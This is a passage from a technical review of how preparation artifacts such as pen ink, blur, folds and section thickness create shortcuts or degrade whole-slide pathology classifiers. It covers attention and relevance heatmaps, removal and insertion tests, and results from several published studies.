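A removal test can therefore miss a shortcut. Suppose the ink tiles in the example had a score of 5, so that the model treated ink as a sign of tumour. Removing the ink would lower the tumour probability only from 0.99 to 0.96, because the tumour tiles also raise it. On a normal slide with ink, where the other 40% of the attention goes to tissue with a score of −2, removing the ink would lower the probability from 0.90 to 0.12. The most informative slides for a removal test are therefore marked normal slides and marked tumour slides whose tissue does not give a high tumour probability on its own.

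### How the display can mislead

Heatmaps usually rescale the weights. CLAM colours tiles by their percentile within the slide, while *Spatial Blindness in Whole-Slide Multiple Instance Learning* (2026) rescales each slide's weights to between 0 and 1. In both cases every slide has tiles in the brightest colour, whether they hold most of the attention or hardly more than the rest. A more useful measure is enrichment, which is the share of attention on the tiles a detector has flagged, divided by their share of all tiles. In the first section's example, ink made up 0.5% of the tiles and received 67% of the attention, so its enrichment is about 134.

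*Spatial Blindness* omits non-tissue tiles from its heatmaps, using the same tissue mask that selected the model's input, so the heatmaps cover everything the model received. A stricter mask for the heatmaps would hide the tiles of glass and ink that a reader looking for shortcuts most needs to see. The paper treats its heatmaps only as qualitative evidence. In its examples, an existing model, TransMIL, spreads more attention onto background than the paper's own model does, but that does not establish that the background affected any diagnosis.

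### Passing the score back to the pixels

An attention heatmap cannot show which part of a tile mattered. Layer-wise relevance propagation, a technique from 2015, assigns a value to every pixel by working backwards from the network's output score, one layer at a time. At each layer, it divides the relevance R_j of each neuron j among the neurons i that feed into it, in proportion to their contributions z_ij. Each contribution is the activation of neuron i multiplied by the strength of its connection to j.

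Hägele, Seegerer and colleagues (2019), in *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, used two versions of this rule. For the final classification layer it was

R_i = Σ_j [z_ij / (S_j + ε · sign(S_j))] R_j, with S_j = Σ_i z_ij and ε = 1

The small number ε prevents division by a value close to zero. For the earlier, convolutional layers, they counted only the positive amounts z⁺_ij:

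R_i = Σ_j [z⁺_ij / Σ_i z⁺_ij] R_j

Suppose the output score is 4 and three neurons contributed 3, 2 and −1. The first rule gives them relevances of 3/5 × 4 = 2.4, 2/5 × 4 = 1.6 and −1/5 × 4 = −0.8. These add up to 3.2 instead of 4 because ε, which is 1 here, raises the denominator from 4 to 5. If the first neuron had received 6, 2 and −3 from the layer below, the second rule would divide its 2.4 into 1.8, 0.6 and 0. The rule divides the third neuron's −0.8 in the same way, so some pixels end up with negative relevance. Hägele and colleagues coloured pixels red if they counted as evidence for cancer and blue if they counted as evidence against it.

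They trained a separate network for each of three cancers in TCGA (melanoma, breast cancer and lung adenocarcinoma), using tiles of 200 by 200 pixels from 149 cases in total. To check the heatmaps, a pathologist labelled 8,486 cells on five larger images per cancer. The relevance around each cell separated cancer cells from the others clearly better than random heatmaps did. It worked less well for melanoma, where two images contained many immune cells that also received some positive relevance. Without those two images, the AUROC for melanoma was 0.94. Because the heatmaps mostly highlighted the right cells under normal conditions, it is more informative when they highlight something else.

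### Three biases made visible

Hägele and colleagues then studied heatmaps from networks trained on data with a known fault. In the experiment closest to a pen mark, they replaced a 5-by-5-pixel square in the top left corner of every cancer tile with a single colour similar to the stain. The square covered 25 of 40,000 pixels and was hardly visible on some tiles. A network trained on these tiles classified test tiles altered in the same way with 100% accuracy. The heatmaps showed that the network relied on the corner and ignored the cells, and a single affected tile was enough to reveal this.

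Another fault came from an existing dataset of 2,116 breast cancer tiles, in which each label described only the cell at the centre. Heatmaps averaged over 896 test tiles showed that a network trained on this dataset had learned to concentrate on the centre, and it sometimes missed cancer elsewhere. Hägele and colleagues then trained another network on random crops of 120 by 120 pixels, so that the labelled cell was no longer always central. The heatmaps' AUROC for picking out cancer cells improved by 5%. They call this a trend, and the evidence is modest because it comes from seven images and measures how well the heatmaps match the cells, not how accurately the network classifies tiles.

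In the last experiment, they left dead tissue out of the melanoma training set. The network then treated some of it as cancer, assigning positive relevance to half of the dead areas in five test images. A network trained on images that included dead tissue told it apart from tumour. The error came from a gap in the training data rather than a correlation with the label, so it is not a shortcut, but folds or blur could cause a similar error if developers trained only on clean tiles.

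Hägele and colleagues argue that heatmaps can expose such faults without a large labelled test set from elsewhere. But the planted square was an easy case because it always appeared in the same corner, no tumour feature could explain heatmap relevance there, and the researchers knew what to look for. They suggest folds or tears could correlate with a diagnosis by chance, but did not test a network on real ones.

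### Artifacts without a location

Heatmaps work best for artifacts that occupy their own region of the slide. Rai (2026), in *CPathOGen*, points out that knowing where a model focuses does not show which feature there influenced it, and that a slide's appearance depends on its preparation as well as the tissue. *SCALE* (2026) makes the same criticism of attention maps. For example, if a laboratory cuts its tumour sections too thick, a classifier that has learned to use thickness could produce a heatmap concentrated on the overlapping nuclei, as could one that has learned to recognise cancer cells.

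Hospital differences also have no region that stands out as the source of the signal, since foundation models encode them in almost every tile. Kömen and colleagues also measured the distance from one tumour tile to other tiles in the models' vector space. Tumour tiles from another hospital were as far away as normal tiles from the same hospital. A classifier built on such vectors could have a heatmap that covers the tumour neatly and still fail on slides from a new hospital.

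### Planted ink and blur on whole slides

Hägele and colleagues worked with single tiles. Albuquerque, Yüce and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing the Interpretability of Attention Maps in Digital Pathology*, tested attention maps on whole slides from CAMELYON16, a public collection of 399 lymph node slides from breast cancer patients, some with metastases. The team altered tiles only on the metastatic slides, by drawing a red line to imitate a pen mark, blurring the tile or printing the words "Clever Hans" on it. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner. The team then trained attention-based models on the altered collection and tested them on slides altered in the same way.

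In one series of experiments, the researchers altered some tiles on every metastatic slide and varied how many. In the other, they altered about half the tiles on a varying share of the metastatic slides. For all three types of alteration, the AUROC generally rose with the amount, which confirms that the models were using the planted artifacts. Altering a few tiles on every metastatic slide misled the models more easily than altering more tiles on only some of them. Most real pen marks are closer to the second series, since only some of the slides in an archive have them.

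To judge the attention maps, Albuquerque and colleagues ran each model on the same slide with and without the alteration and kept the slides on which the prediction changed. A map passed if altered tiles were more common among the top 20% of tiles by attention than on the whole slide. The share of maps that passed rose with the amount of alteration, so attention tended to move to the artifact when the model was using it.

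The criterion is lenient. If half of the tiles are altered, a map passes when 51% of its top tiles are altered, so a random map would pass about half the time. No map can pass when an artifact affects every tile, as freezing does, because the top tiles can't have a higher share of altered tiles than the whole slide. The test also included only slides on which the prediction had changed, so it can't measure how often attention falls on artifacts that don't affect the diagnosis.

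Blur strongly rearranged the attention weights. Albuquerque and colleagues suspect this is because the model has trouble extracting information from blurred tiles. Attention can therefore shift when blur merely degrades the image, so an unusual attention map on a blurred slide is weak evidence of a shortcut.

### Heatmaps that carry a sign

Multiplying a tile's attention by its score, as in the invented example, shows whether the tile counts as evidence for or against tumour, which attention alone does not. The formula works only if the classifier after pooling is linear and the model scores each tile independently. Many newer models let tiles influence one another before pooling, so a tile's vector can contain information from an inked neighbour.

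*xMIL* (Hense, Jamshidi Idaji, Eberle and co-workers, 2024) extends layer-wise relevance propagation to multiple-instance models, giving each tile a positive or negative score. Under its criteria, an explanation should distinguish evidence for the prediction from evidence against it, rank tiles correctly and account for the way a tile's meaning can depend on the rest of the slide. In tests on three artificial problems and four real collections of slides, the *xMIL* heatmaps were more faithful than earlier kinds, especially for predicting molecular markers. Researchers commonly measure faithfulness with a removal test, in which they remove tiles in order of their scores and see how quickly the prediction changes.

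Heatmaps are widely used to validate multiple-instance models, but Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attention Heatmaps*, say that hardly anyone has investigated whether the heatmaps themselves are valid. Schirris, Marcus and colleagues (2025), in *From Explainable to Explained AI*, say that methods for showing an explanation is false are lacking. Even a faithful heatmap doesn't show how the model combines its evidence, as Luo, Hense and colleagues (2026) note in *Symb-xMIL*. For example, a model might call a slide tumour only if it has both ink and crowded nuclei. A heatmap would highlight both without showing that neither is enough alone.

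### Heatmaps on real artifacts

Attention maps that highlight real preparation artifacts are often hard to interpret. *Finding Regions of Interest in Whole Slide Images Using Multiple Instance Learning* (2024) trained several attention-based models to detect tumour on frozen slides. Many tiles contained background, partly because frozen sections crack and partly because the low magnification put more glass into each tile. From the attention maps, the tile scores and the condition of the slides, the paper concludes that the models had probably learned to distinguish something other than tumour. All the slides were frozen, so the models cannot have been separating frozen from paraffin sections. They could have been using cracks if these were more common in one class, but the maps alone do not show that the models needed them.

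*A self-supervised framework for learning whole slide representations* (2024) describes the opposite pattern. Its slide-level model gave high attention to dense tumour and low attention to blood, dead tissue and processing artifacts. This is encouraging, but the model was trained without diagnostic labels, so it could not have learned to associate an artifact with a diagnosis. A classifier trained on its output still could. The maps also show attention only in the last layer, and information from an artifact could have reached other tiles in earlier layers.

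### The CAMELYON16 scanner-mark audit

Parreño Centeno and colleagues combined attention maps with a removal test. They used 244 of the CAMELYON16 slides, 110 with metastases and 134 without, and trained CLAM on 4,000 random tiles per slide from the area that CLAM's tissue detection had accepted. They ran five-fold cross-validation three times, so each slide had predictions from three models that had not trained on it. The average AUROC was 0.886.

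Reviewers who did not know which slide they were looking at found 40 scanner marks that the tissue detection had failed to exclude, spread across 27 slides. On one slide, the 100 tiles with the highest attention included some at the marks. To test whether such tiles affected the diagnosis, Parreño Centeno and colleagues removed every tile that their artifact detector classified as more than 50% background and reran the unchanged models on the rest.

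The effect was largest on slide tumor_008, which does contain a metastasis. Mostly-background tiles made up 19.5% of its input (about 780 of 4,000 tiles) but received 94.9% of the attention and accounted for 96.4% of the total absolute contribution, the sum of |a_k g_k| over all tiles. Removing them lowered the average tumour probability from 0.959 to 0.153 and changed all three models' predictions from tumour to normal.

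Converting these probabilities back into margins gives about +3.2 before removal and −1.7 after it. These figures are rough because the probabilities are averages over three models, but they imply that the models classified the slide as normal from the other 3,220 tiles, which hold most of the tissue. The models detected the metastasis on this slide only with the help of tiles that were mostly empty.

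This was unusual among the marked slides. Removing the marks changed at least one model's answer on 4 of the 27 slides, but changed two or more models' answers on only one, which must be tumor_008. On each of the other three, only one model's answer changed, so removal changed 6 of the 81 answers, or 7%. This count misses smaller effects, since a probability can fall from 0.95 to 0.55 without changing the answer.

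The researchers also ran the test on 17 slides for which CLAM gave a different answer, in all three training runs, from a version trained on tiles chosen by a stricter rule. These slides show how differently the same removal can work out:

| Slide | Tumour probability before removal | After removal | Models that changed their answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| tumor_049 | 0.928 | 0.084 | 3 of 3 |
| normal_079 | 0.264 | 0.495 | 2 of 3 |
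| tumor_006 | 0.945 | 0.959 | 0 of 3 |
| tumor_024 | 0.983 | 0.986 | 0 of 3 |

On normal_079, the mostly-background tiles had supported the correct answer, normal. On tumor_004, they received 2.9 times their proportional share of the attention, by number of tiles, and 2.8 times their share of the absolute contribution, but removing them changed the probability by only 0.040. Under the removal formula, this can happen if the remaining tiles favour tumour about as strongly as the removed ones. In that case g_R and g_0 are nearly equal, and the attention passes to tiles that give the same answer. A reader of the tumor_004 heatmap would have suspected a serious problem that the removal test did not confirm.

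### What caused the change on tumor_008

The tumor_008 result is good evidence that the models relied on mostly-background tiles there, but much weaker evidence that they relied on the scanner mark, because the test removed all such tiles, wherever they were. Parreño Centeno and colleagues note this limitation and do not claim that the mark caused the change.

Their other results give a reason to doubt that it did. Removal had an even larger effect on tumor_049, where mostly-background tiles were 45.5% of the input and received 97.5% of the attention. Tumor_049 cannot be one of the 27 marked slides, because tumor_008 had the largest change among those. Mostly-background tiles can therefore dominate a diagnosis even on a slide where the reviewers found no scanner mark.

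Some of the removed tiles may have contained tumour. A tile that is 60% glass is still 40% tissue, and lymph node metastases often begin just under the capsule, near the edge of the node. If the removed tiles held the only visible part of the metastasis, the models would have been right to rely on them. CAMELYON16 includes outlines of the metastases, so this is easy to check by counting the removed tiles that overlap an outline.

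A less likely explanation is that the glass tile revealed which hospital the slide came from. By Kömen and colleagues' counts for CAMELYON16, 95 of 245 slides from one of the two hospitals (39%) and 65 of 154 from the other (42%) show metastases, so knowing the hospital would have helped little in predicting the diagnosis.

Filtering out the background turned a correct answer into a wrong one on this slide. This is consistent with a shortcut, because removing a shortcut should expose the cases in which the model had no other basis for its answer. The test does not show that filtering out background would improve diagnosis.

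### Removing equally many other tiles

The missing control is to remove the same number of other tiles from the same slide and rerun the same models. Albuquerque and colleagues included such a control in a related experiment. They removed the tiles with the largest nuclei from metastatic slides, then repeated the experiment five times with the same number of tiles chosen at random. Removing the large-nucleus tiles lowered the AUROC clearly more than random removal did. They trained new models on the reduced slides instead of testing an unchanged model, but the control works the same way in both cases.

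Which other tiles to remove depends on the question. On tumor_008, removing a random 780 of the remaining 3,220 tiles would be too easy a comparison. The 3,220 tiles share 5.1% of the attention, so a random 780 would hold about 1.2%, and by the formula the probability would stay at about 0.96. That would only confirm that the mostly-background tiles matter more than the others, which the attention weights and the first removal already show.

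To distinguish the effect of the scanner mark from that of ordinary glass, a researcher has to compare tiles that are mostly background. If 100 of the 780 tiles overlapped the mark, the researcher would remove those 100 and record the change in tumour probability, then put them back and remove 100 random unmarked tiles with a similar share of glass, repeating the random removal many times. If removing the mark lowered the probability far more than nearly all of the random removals did, the mark would be the likely cause. Every run should keep the tiles that overlap the outlined metastasis, so that none removes real evidence of tumour.

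If neither removal has much effect, the mark could still matter. Removing the marked tiles increases the attention weights of the remaining glass tiles, and if the model scores both groups as tumour, its prediction stays the same. Removing both groups together, then adding each back by itself, would reveal this.

The 27 marked slides also need a comparison group. Mostly-background tiles can occur on any slide, so the same removal on the 217 unmarked slides would show how often it changes the answer when there is no mark. If the rate were also about 4 in 27, the marks would have no visible effect. At least one model changed its answer on 7 of the 17 slides where the models disagreed, but those slides aren't a suitable comparison because the researchers chose them for their sensitivity to which tiles were selected.

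Removing tiles and rerunning the model also works for pen marks, as long as the ink lies beside the tissue. Where the ink crosses a tumour, removing the tile also removes the tumour cells under the ink, and either loss could lower the tumour probability. Folds have the same problem because they consist of tissue. Freezing and uneven thickness can affect every tile on a slide, which would leave no clean tiles to rerun the model on.

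## Adding ink, blur, folds and thickness changes to clean slides

In an insertion test, the reverse of a removal test, a researcher adds an artifact to clean slides with known diagnoses and reruns the unchanged model. The tissue is the same before and after, so any change in the model's output must come from the artifact. The test therefore suits folds, uneven thickness and ink across a tumour, where removal tests fail.

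The researcher makes several copies of each slide in which the artifact gets steadily worse, for example ink over 5%, 15% and 30% of the tissue, or blur with a growing radius. For each copy, the result is the change in the tumour-versus-normal margin:

change = margin with the artifact − margin without it

Changes in the classifier's output need to be averaged separately for tumour slides and normal slides. The artifact also has to be added to the slide image before the software cuts the image into tiles, because ink that the tissue detector classifies as tissue adds tiles to the model's input.

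Comparing naturally good and poor slides is easier than adding artifacts to clean ones, but the results are much harder to interpret. *How to learn with intentional mistakes* (2022) trained networks to find ovarian cancer on TCGA slides from one hospital with good preparation. Their median accuracy was 96.2% on other slides from that hospital and 82.2% on those from a hospital with poorer slides. But the two hospitals also differed in other ways, and the pathologists' quality ratings took into account how much living tumour a slide contained, which is a property of the disease. Adding artifacts to a clean slide keeps the patient, hospital and tissue the same.

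### Two patterns with the same accuracy

In this invented example, a test set has 100 tumour slides and 100 normal slides. A researcher adds ink to test a network that has learned to treat ink as a sign of tumour, and adds blur to test another that does not treat ink this way but needs sharp nuclei to recognise cancer.

| Tissue affected | Ink: tumour slides called tumour | Ink: normal slides called tumour | Blur: tumour slides called tumour | Blur: normal slides called tumour | Accuracy in either test |
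|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90 | 10 | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| 5% | 93 | 18 | 85 | 10 | 87.5% |
| 15% | 96 | 33 | 72 | 9 | 81.5% |
| 30% | 98 | 56 | 50 | 8 | 71% |

Accuracy falls by the same amount in both tests, so distinguishing a shortcut from degradation requires separate counts for tumour and normal slides. Ink makes one network label more slides of both classes as tumour, so it finds 8 more tumours and raises 46 more false alarms. Blur makes the other network miss 40 of the 90 tumours it had found and hardly affects its results on normal slides. If only the tumour slides in the test set had ink, as might happen in an archive, the ink would seem to help, because accuracy would rise from 90% to 94%.

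AUROC can stay the same even when a classifier relies on the shortcut. Suppose each step up in ink severity adds 2 points to the tumour margin of every slide. The slides keep their order, so the AUROC doesn't change, but a growing number of normal slides cross the cutoff for tumour. The researcher should therefore set the cutoff on the clean slides, keep it fixed and count the errors in each class at every severity.

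The two patterns can also look alike. If blur occurred mainly on normal slides in training, a network could treat it as a sign of normal tissue. The insertion test would then show missed tumours and few false alarms, as in the degradation example. One way to check is to blur only the normal tissue on the tumour slides. Because the tumour stays sharp, a fall in the tumour probability can't come from hidden cancer cells. The equivalent for ink is to draw it on the glass beside the tissue, where it hides nothing.

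### The prostate stress test of 2021

Schömig-Markiefka, Pryalukhin and colleagues (2021) ran the most systematic early test of artefacts added to clean slides, in *Quality control stress test for deep learning-based diagnostic model in digital pathology*. They tested a network that sorts tiles of prostate tissue into tumour, benign glands and other benign tissue. It had been trained on about 1.5 million TCGA tiles and had been more than 98% accurate on external slides. The six test sets came from four institutions and several scanners, and one consisted of the network's own training tiles, as a control.

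Each set had 50,000 tumour tiles, 50,000 tiles of benign glands and 20,000 of other benign tissue, and the network had classified all of them correctly before the test. The researchers measured the effect of each artifact with the F1 score for tumour, which is the Dice score counted in tiles instead of pixels. It was 1 at the start. Leaving aside changes of colour and brightness, these were the artifacts:

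| Artifact | How the researchers made it | Severity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | Gaussian filter | 16 levels | 0.7% of tumour tiles missed at level 1, 5% at level 2, more at each level after that |
| Image compression | Lower JPEG quality | From the usual 80% down to 5% | F1 above 0.95 down to 15%, then a sudden fall |
| Mechanical distortion | Warping the tile on a grid | Five grid sizes | F1 0.959 to 0.980 |
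| Dark spots | Three real spots from other slides | One to three per tile | Larger loss with more and bigger spots |
| Synthetic thread | A real thread, with the blur around it | Ten positions | F1 as low as 0.92 |
| Stray skin-type cells | 20 real cell clusters | One to three per tile | Small loss with one, more with three |
| Greasy fingerprint | One real fat drop | One level | F1 just below 0.98 |
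| Flipped tile | No artifact | | F1 above 0.98 |
| Rotated tile | No artifact | | F1 above 0.976 |

The last two rows, for flipping and rotating a tile, give a baseline for the others. Neither change hides any tissue, yet both changed some answers. One reason is that the researchers had kept only tiles with correct answers, some of them just past the cutoff, so a small disturbance could create errors but not correct any. A fingerprint caused about the same loss as rotating the tile, which is weak evidence that grease matters. A thread caused a loss several times larger.

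The errors mostly fit the explanation that the artifacts degraded the image. Blur mainly caused the network to miss tumours. In all but one of the tests, the network misclassified fewer than 0.08% of tiles of benign tissue without glands as tumour. Grad-CAM heatmaps, which show the regions of a tile that a network's last convolutional layer relied on, generally did not highlight the pasted threads, spots and cells. These objects therefore seem to have hidden evidence without the network treating them as evidence. With warping, however, the highlighted regions moved from place to place, and the network produced the most false alarms.

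The result is limited evidence about shortcuts, however, because Schömig-Markiefka and colleagues did not test pen marks or folds. They considered folds too difficult to generate, and pen marks irrelevant to diagnosis because laboratories scan slides before pathologists get them. The argument about pen marks is fair for the slides a finished product will process, but a network can learn from ink in its training archive. Adding pen marks to clean slides would show whether this one had.

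The choice of test tiles also affected the results. The network withstood every artifact better on its own training tiles, so a stress test on training data will understate the damage. For some artifacts, three of the sets had up to four times as many false alarms as two of the others. The benign tiles in those three sets came from right beside tumours and often showed early precancerous changes. The network gave these tiles a higher tumour probability even before the artifacts were added, so a smaller disturbance could push them over the cutoff.

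The effect on slide-level results would depend on how much tumour the slide contains. Losing 5% of the tumour tiles would hardly matter on a slide with thousands of them, but it could matter a great deal in a biopsy with one small cancerous gland.

### Simulating folds and ink

The fraction of light that passes through two layers of tissue is the product of the fractions that each layer transmits. If one layer transmits 60% of the light at some point and the other 50%, a fold transmits 30%. A researcher can therefore simulate a fold by copying a strip of tissue, laying it over the neighbouring strip and multiplying the two images in each colour channel. The simulated fold will lack the blur that appears in a scan where tissue rises out of the focal plane.

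The alternative is to cut real artifacts out of other slides and paste them in. Parreño Centeno and colleagues did this to test CONCH v1.5, a recent pathology foundation model with about 303 million parameters. They first trained it to label each pixel of breast cancer tiles as tumour or stroma, the supporting tissue around a tumour. The artifacts came from annotated slides that were not used in training. Software rotated and resized the pieces, softened their edges and placed them at random until they covered about 5%, 15% or 30% of the tile. The correct labels were left unchanged, even under the artifacts.

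They ran this test on 288 tiles that already had a trace of artifact. The Dice score, averaged over tumour and stroma, was 0.914 before they inserted more artifacts and 0.836 when the artifacts covered 30% of the tile. If the model had guessed under the artifacts and done as well as before elsewhere, the score should have fallen to about 0.79, so it evidently inferred some of the hidden area from the surroundings. Current models are thus still vulnerable to artifacts that cover a lot of tissue, though this one's score fell fairly modestly. Parreño Centeno and colleagues also trained with pasted artifacts, which is a possible remedy.

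This experiment can't reveal a shortcut because it averages over tumour and stroma, which hides the direction of the errors, and because the pasted pieces mix pen, folds, blur and other defects. A model that classified ink as tumour but ignored folds would show a single, unremarkable drop in the average.

### Making realistic blur

A 40× objective typically has a depth of field of about 1 micrometre, according to *Computational pathology for musculoskeletal conditions using machine learning*, and sections are several times thicker, so some of the tissue in any section is slightly out of focus. Larger areas blur when the scanner sets the wrong focus along a whole strip, and the entire slide blurs when it focuses on dirt on the coverslip.

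Kohlberger, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Whole-Slide Image Focus Quality*, built a network called ConvFocus to grade blur, and in doing so found out how hard it is to simulate. They started with about 166,000 small image patches that three people had independently judged to be in focus, and made blurred copies at 29 levels. Earlier researchers had used a Gaussian filter, which replaces each pixel with an average of its surroundings that gives most weight to the centre. In a real lens, an out-of-focus point spreads into a fairly even disc, an effect photographers call bokeh. Kohlberger and colleagues therefore averaged over a disc. For levels c from 1 to 28 its radius was roughly

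r = 1.4 × exp(3c / 28) pixels

At 0.25 micrometres per pixel, the radius is 0.6 micrometres at level 5, 1.0 at level 10 and 3.0 at level 20. For comparison, a nucleus is roughly 8 micrometres wide. The steps are exponential because evenly spaced ones matched the visible differences less well.

To check the network's grades, a pathologist outlined and graded regions of real blur on seven slides, each digitised by two scanners, spending 8 to 16 hours per slide. A first version of the network, trained on plain Gaussian blur, classified almost all the blurred patches as sharp, and its grades correlated slightly negatively with the pathologist's (−0.27 for one scanner and −0.13 for the other).

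The cause was that blurring a finished scan with software smooths away camera sensor noise and the blocky traces of JPEG compression, which people hardly notice. In a real scan, both arise after the lens has blurred the image. When Kohlberger and colleagues put noise and compression back into the blurred copies, the correlations rose to 0.79 and 0.92. Replacing the Gaussian filter with the disc raised them further, to 0.81 and 0.94. The disc made more difference for severe blur, which the Gaussian version graded as moderate.

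They also scanned one lymph node slide 21 times, moving the focus by 0.4 micrometres each time. ConvFocus correctly graded the patches as more blurred the further the scanner moved from the plane of focus in either direction.

A classifier may react to software blur because the image is unnaturally smooth, not because the nuclei are unclear, so simulated blur needs the scanner's noise and compression added back. Similarly, when ink or folds are pasted from slides with different compression, the classifier may react to that difference. A useful control is to paste clean tissue from the same source slides, cut to the same outlines. If the clean tissue changes the model's predictions as much as the ink does, the ink isn't the cause.

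### When blur starts to hide cancer

Kohlberger and colleagues then examined how blur affects LYNA, a network that detects breast cancer metastases in lymph nodes, on the 128 test slides of CAMELYON16. First they grouped the patches by how blurred ConvFocus graded them and measured LYNA's AUROC in each group. Then they added the same amount of artificial blur to every patch and measured AUROC again, repeating this for a range of blur strengths.

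Blurred regions of real slides may contain different tissue, such as fat or section edges, which could confound the comparison of real blur. Artificial blur avoids this problem because the same patches appear at every strength. In both experiments LYNA's performance declined gradually and consistently, with no sudden failure. Performance was measured by AUROC, so the decline means that blur made tumour and normal tissue harder to tell apart. AUROC could not have detected a uniform shift towards one answer.

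The prostate test gives a better idea of where the losses start. At blur level 2, the network missed 2,476 of the 50,000 tumour tiles. Even with no false alarms, its F1 score would be 0.975, about the same as the worst score from rotating the tiles. Blur therefore begins to lower performance more than rotation, which hides nothing, at roughly level 2. According to Schömig-Markiefka and colleagues, pathologists still consider this much blur tolerable.

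The amount of blur at level 2 is less certain. The researchers describe level 1 as a filter 1 pixel wide and level 2 as a filter 3 pixels wide. But a 1-pixel filter leaves an image unchanged, and the network still missed 372 tumour tiles at level 1. Either the published widths are radii, or another step, such as saving the image again, caused the errors. The exact level should therefore not serve as a quality limit for other models.

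Schömig-Markiefka and colleagues point out that guidelines from the Royal College of Pathologists and the College of American Pathologists set no measurable threshold for focus and left pathologists to decide whether an image was sharp enough for a diagnosis. That judgement doesn't protect a classifier, because the study found that classifiers can miss tumours on images a pathologist would accept. The researchers suggest including stress tests with simulated artifacts in the clinical validation of diagnostic software.

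To find out which cancers the network misses first, the researchers grouped the tiles it got wrong at level 4, and a specialist in prostate pathology examined the groups. The missed tumours were mainly of two kinds. Some tiles contained at most a few cancerous glands. Others showed well-differentiated cancer (Gleason 3 + 3, the lowest grade in common use) or cancer that resembles benign overgrowth. These tumours look much like normal glands even in a sharp image, so the network presumably depends on fine detail to recognise them.

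The false alarms came from benign glands with inflammation, precancerous changes, debris inside them, or gaps where the surrounding tissue had shrunk away, all of which often accompany cancer. Blur can cause false alarms in lymph nodes too. Kohlberger and colleagues cite earlier work in which LYNA classified out-of-focus germinal centres, the round clusters where immune cells multiply, as metastases. In one of their examples, LYNA labelled a blurred scan strip as free of tumour.

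The errors therefore depend on what the blurred tissue resembles, and an average over all tumours can hide the worst of them. A useful insertion test would report small metastases and low-grade tumours separately. It should also include benign tissue that resembles cancer, because almost any model will look safe if tested only on ordinary fat and muscle.

### Cutting the same block at several thicknesses

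Researchers can vary section thickness without simulation by cutting the same block again. *Impact of Tissue Thickness on Computational Quantification of Features* (Shah, Polónia and colleagues, 2025) did this with normal thyroid tissue from 16 operations. One technician cut every block twice at each of eight thicknesses from 0.5 to 10 micrometres, producing 256 slides. The laboratory stained all of them in a single batch and scanned them on one machine, so little except thickness could differ.

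Thicker sections were darker and had more contrast between neighbouring pixels. In software measurements of 94.5 million nuclei, the nuclei were darker and less varied in texture in thicker sections, and their size increased up to a section thickness of 4 micrometres. From about 5 micrometres, blur made their edges harder to trace. Contrast, nuclear darkness and nuclear texture differed significantly from those of 3-micrometre sections at 5 micrometres but not at 4.

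Two hospitals could therefore both stay within the routine 2 to 5 micrometres and still produce measurably different nuclei. A classifier could use that difference as a shortcut if one hospital supplied most of the tumours. Large, dark nuclei are also a common sign of cancer, so a classifier might be more likely to label a thick benign section "tumour" even without such a correlation. Shah and colleagues did not test a classifier, so both effects remain possibilities. They also note that many laboratories do not have to record section thickness. Where it is not recorded, nobody can check whether it correlates with the diagnosis.

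Most of the darkening in thicker sections follows from the Beer-Lambert law, which states that absorbance is proportional to the distance light travels through a material. If a 3-micrometre section transmits 50% of the light at some point, a 6-micrometre section transmits about 25%. This makes it easy to simulate the change in brightness on an existing scan, but not the overlapping nuclei or the effect on focusing. In Yagi and Gilbertson (2008), *A relationship between slide quality and image quality in whole slide imaging*, scanners needed significantly more focus points for 7-micrometre sections than for 3-micrometre ones, and thinner sections gave better images. A test that only darkens the image will therefore probably underestimate the effect of thickness.

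Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026), in *EXPOSE*, tested a current model on real sections of different thickness. They trained a linear classifier on image vectors from H0-mini, a compact pathology foundation model, to predict whether prostate cancer would return within five years. The training images showed small round tumour samples from surgically removed prostates, cut at the standard 2.5 micrometres. The AUROC was 0.682 on other standard sections, 0.605 on sections of 1 micrometre and 0.582 on sections of 10 micrometres.

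The classifier lost about two fifths of its above-chance performance on the thin sections and more than half on the thick ones. It lost none on images of the standard samples from a second scanner (0.686). Using a foundation model therefore does not remove the problem, at least at extreme thicknesses. Diagnostic sections are not normally 1 or 10 micrometres thick, so the loss between two ordinary laboratories is likely to be smaller.

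Relapse is also a much fainter signal than the presence of a tumour. Shah and colleagues expect thickness changes to have fairly little effect on finding large tumours at low magnification, and to do more harm to tasks such as counting dividing cells. An experiment combining the two studies would settle this for cancer detection. Researchers would cut blocks with and without tumour at 2, 3, 4 and 5 micrometres and report the change in score separately for each class.

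### Models that answer in words

Vision-language models take an image and a question and answer in text. *Do Pathology Vision-Language Models Truly See Pathology?* (2026) gradually blurred the images in a set of pathology questions, and several models stayed about as accurate under moderate or even strong blur. Several models tuned for pathology also kept much of their accuracy when the researchers removed the image or swapped it for another, so they must have been getting many answers from the wording of the questions. Stable accuracy under blur is therefore not enough to show that a model is robust. An insertion test on a vision-language model needs a blank image as a control, because an artifact can't do much harm to a model that barely uses the image.

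These models can also read text in images. EKFZ for Digital Health's *Potential weakness of popular AI models*, a summary of a 2025 study in *NEJM AI*, reports that general-purpose commercial models largely repeated the labels written on pathology images, even when the labels were false.

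## Choosing a remedy

Removal and insertion tests show whether an artifact hides evidence, acts as a shortcut or makes no difference. If it hides evidence, the remedy has to recover the tissue or train the model to manage without it. If it acts as a shortcut, the remedy has to break the link between the artifact and the diagnosis, which many obvious repairs fail to do. For example, if pathologists marked mainly tumour slides, repairing the marked slides alters mainly tumour slides, and any trace the repair leaves can replace the ink as a sign of tumour.

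### Going back to the glass

Rescanning a blurred slide recovers detail that software cannot restore, as long as the tissue lies flat. In *Convolutional neural networks can accurately distinguish four histologic growth patterns*, a study of lung cancer, researchers checked the scans from two institutions for blur by eye and rescanned the affected slides. The study also used TCGA slides, which outside researchers can't rescan. Any blur in the TCGA scans would remain, making blur a better clue to a slide's source after the other slides were rescanned.

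Folds, tears and uneven thickness require a new section from the block. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) write in *Patch-to-Global* that re-cutting and rescanning are often impractical because of the cost, the time and the risk of using up the tissue. The new section also comes from slightly deeper in the block, so it may not contain a very small tumour, and a pathologist has to confirm the label again.

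Pen marks can be wiped off, but they are part of the medical record and should usually stay, according to Ali, Alham and colleagues (2019) in *Ink Removal from Histopathology Whole Slide Images*. Ramanathan, Han and colleagues point out in *Ink Removal in Whole Slide Images using Hallucinated Data* that cleaning and rescanning also doubles the pathologist's workload and can damage the slides. This is rarely feasible for a large archive but worthwhile for a few dozen slides, because scans of the same tissue with and without real ink are the best material for testing less laborious remedies.

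### Dropping slides or tiles

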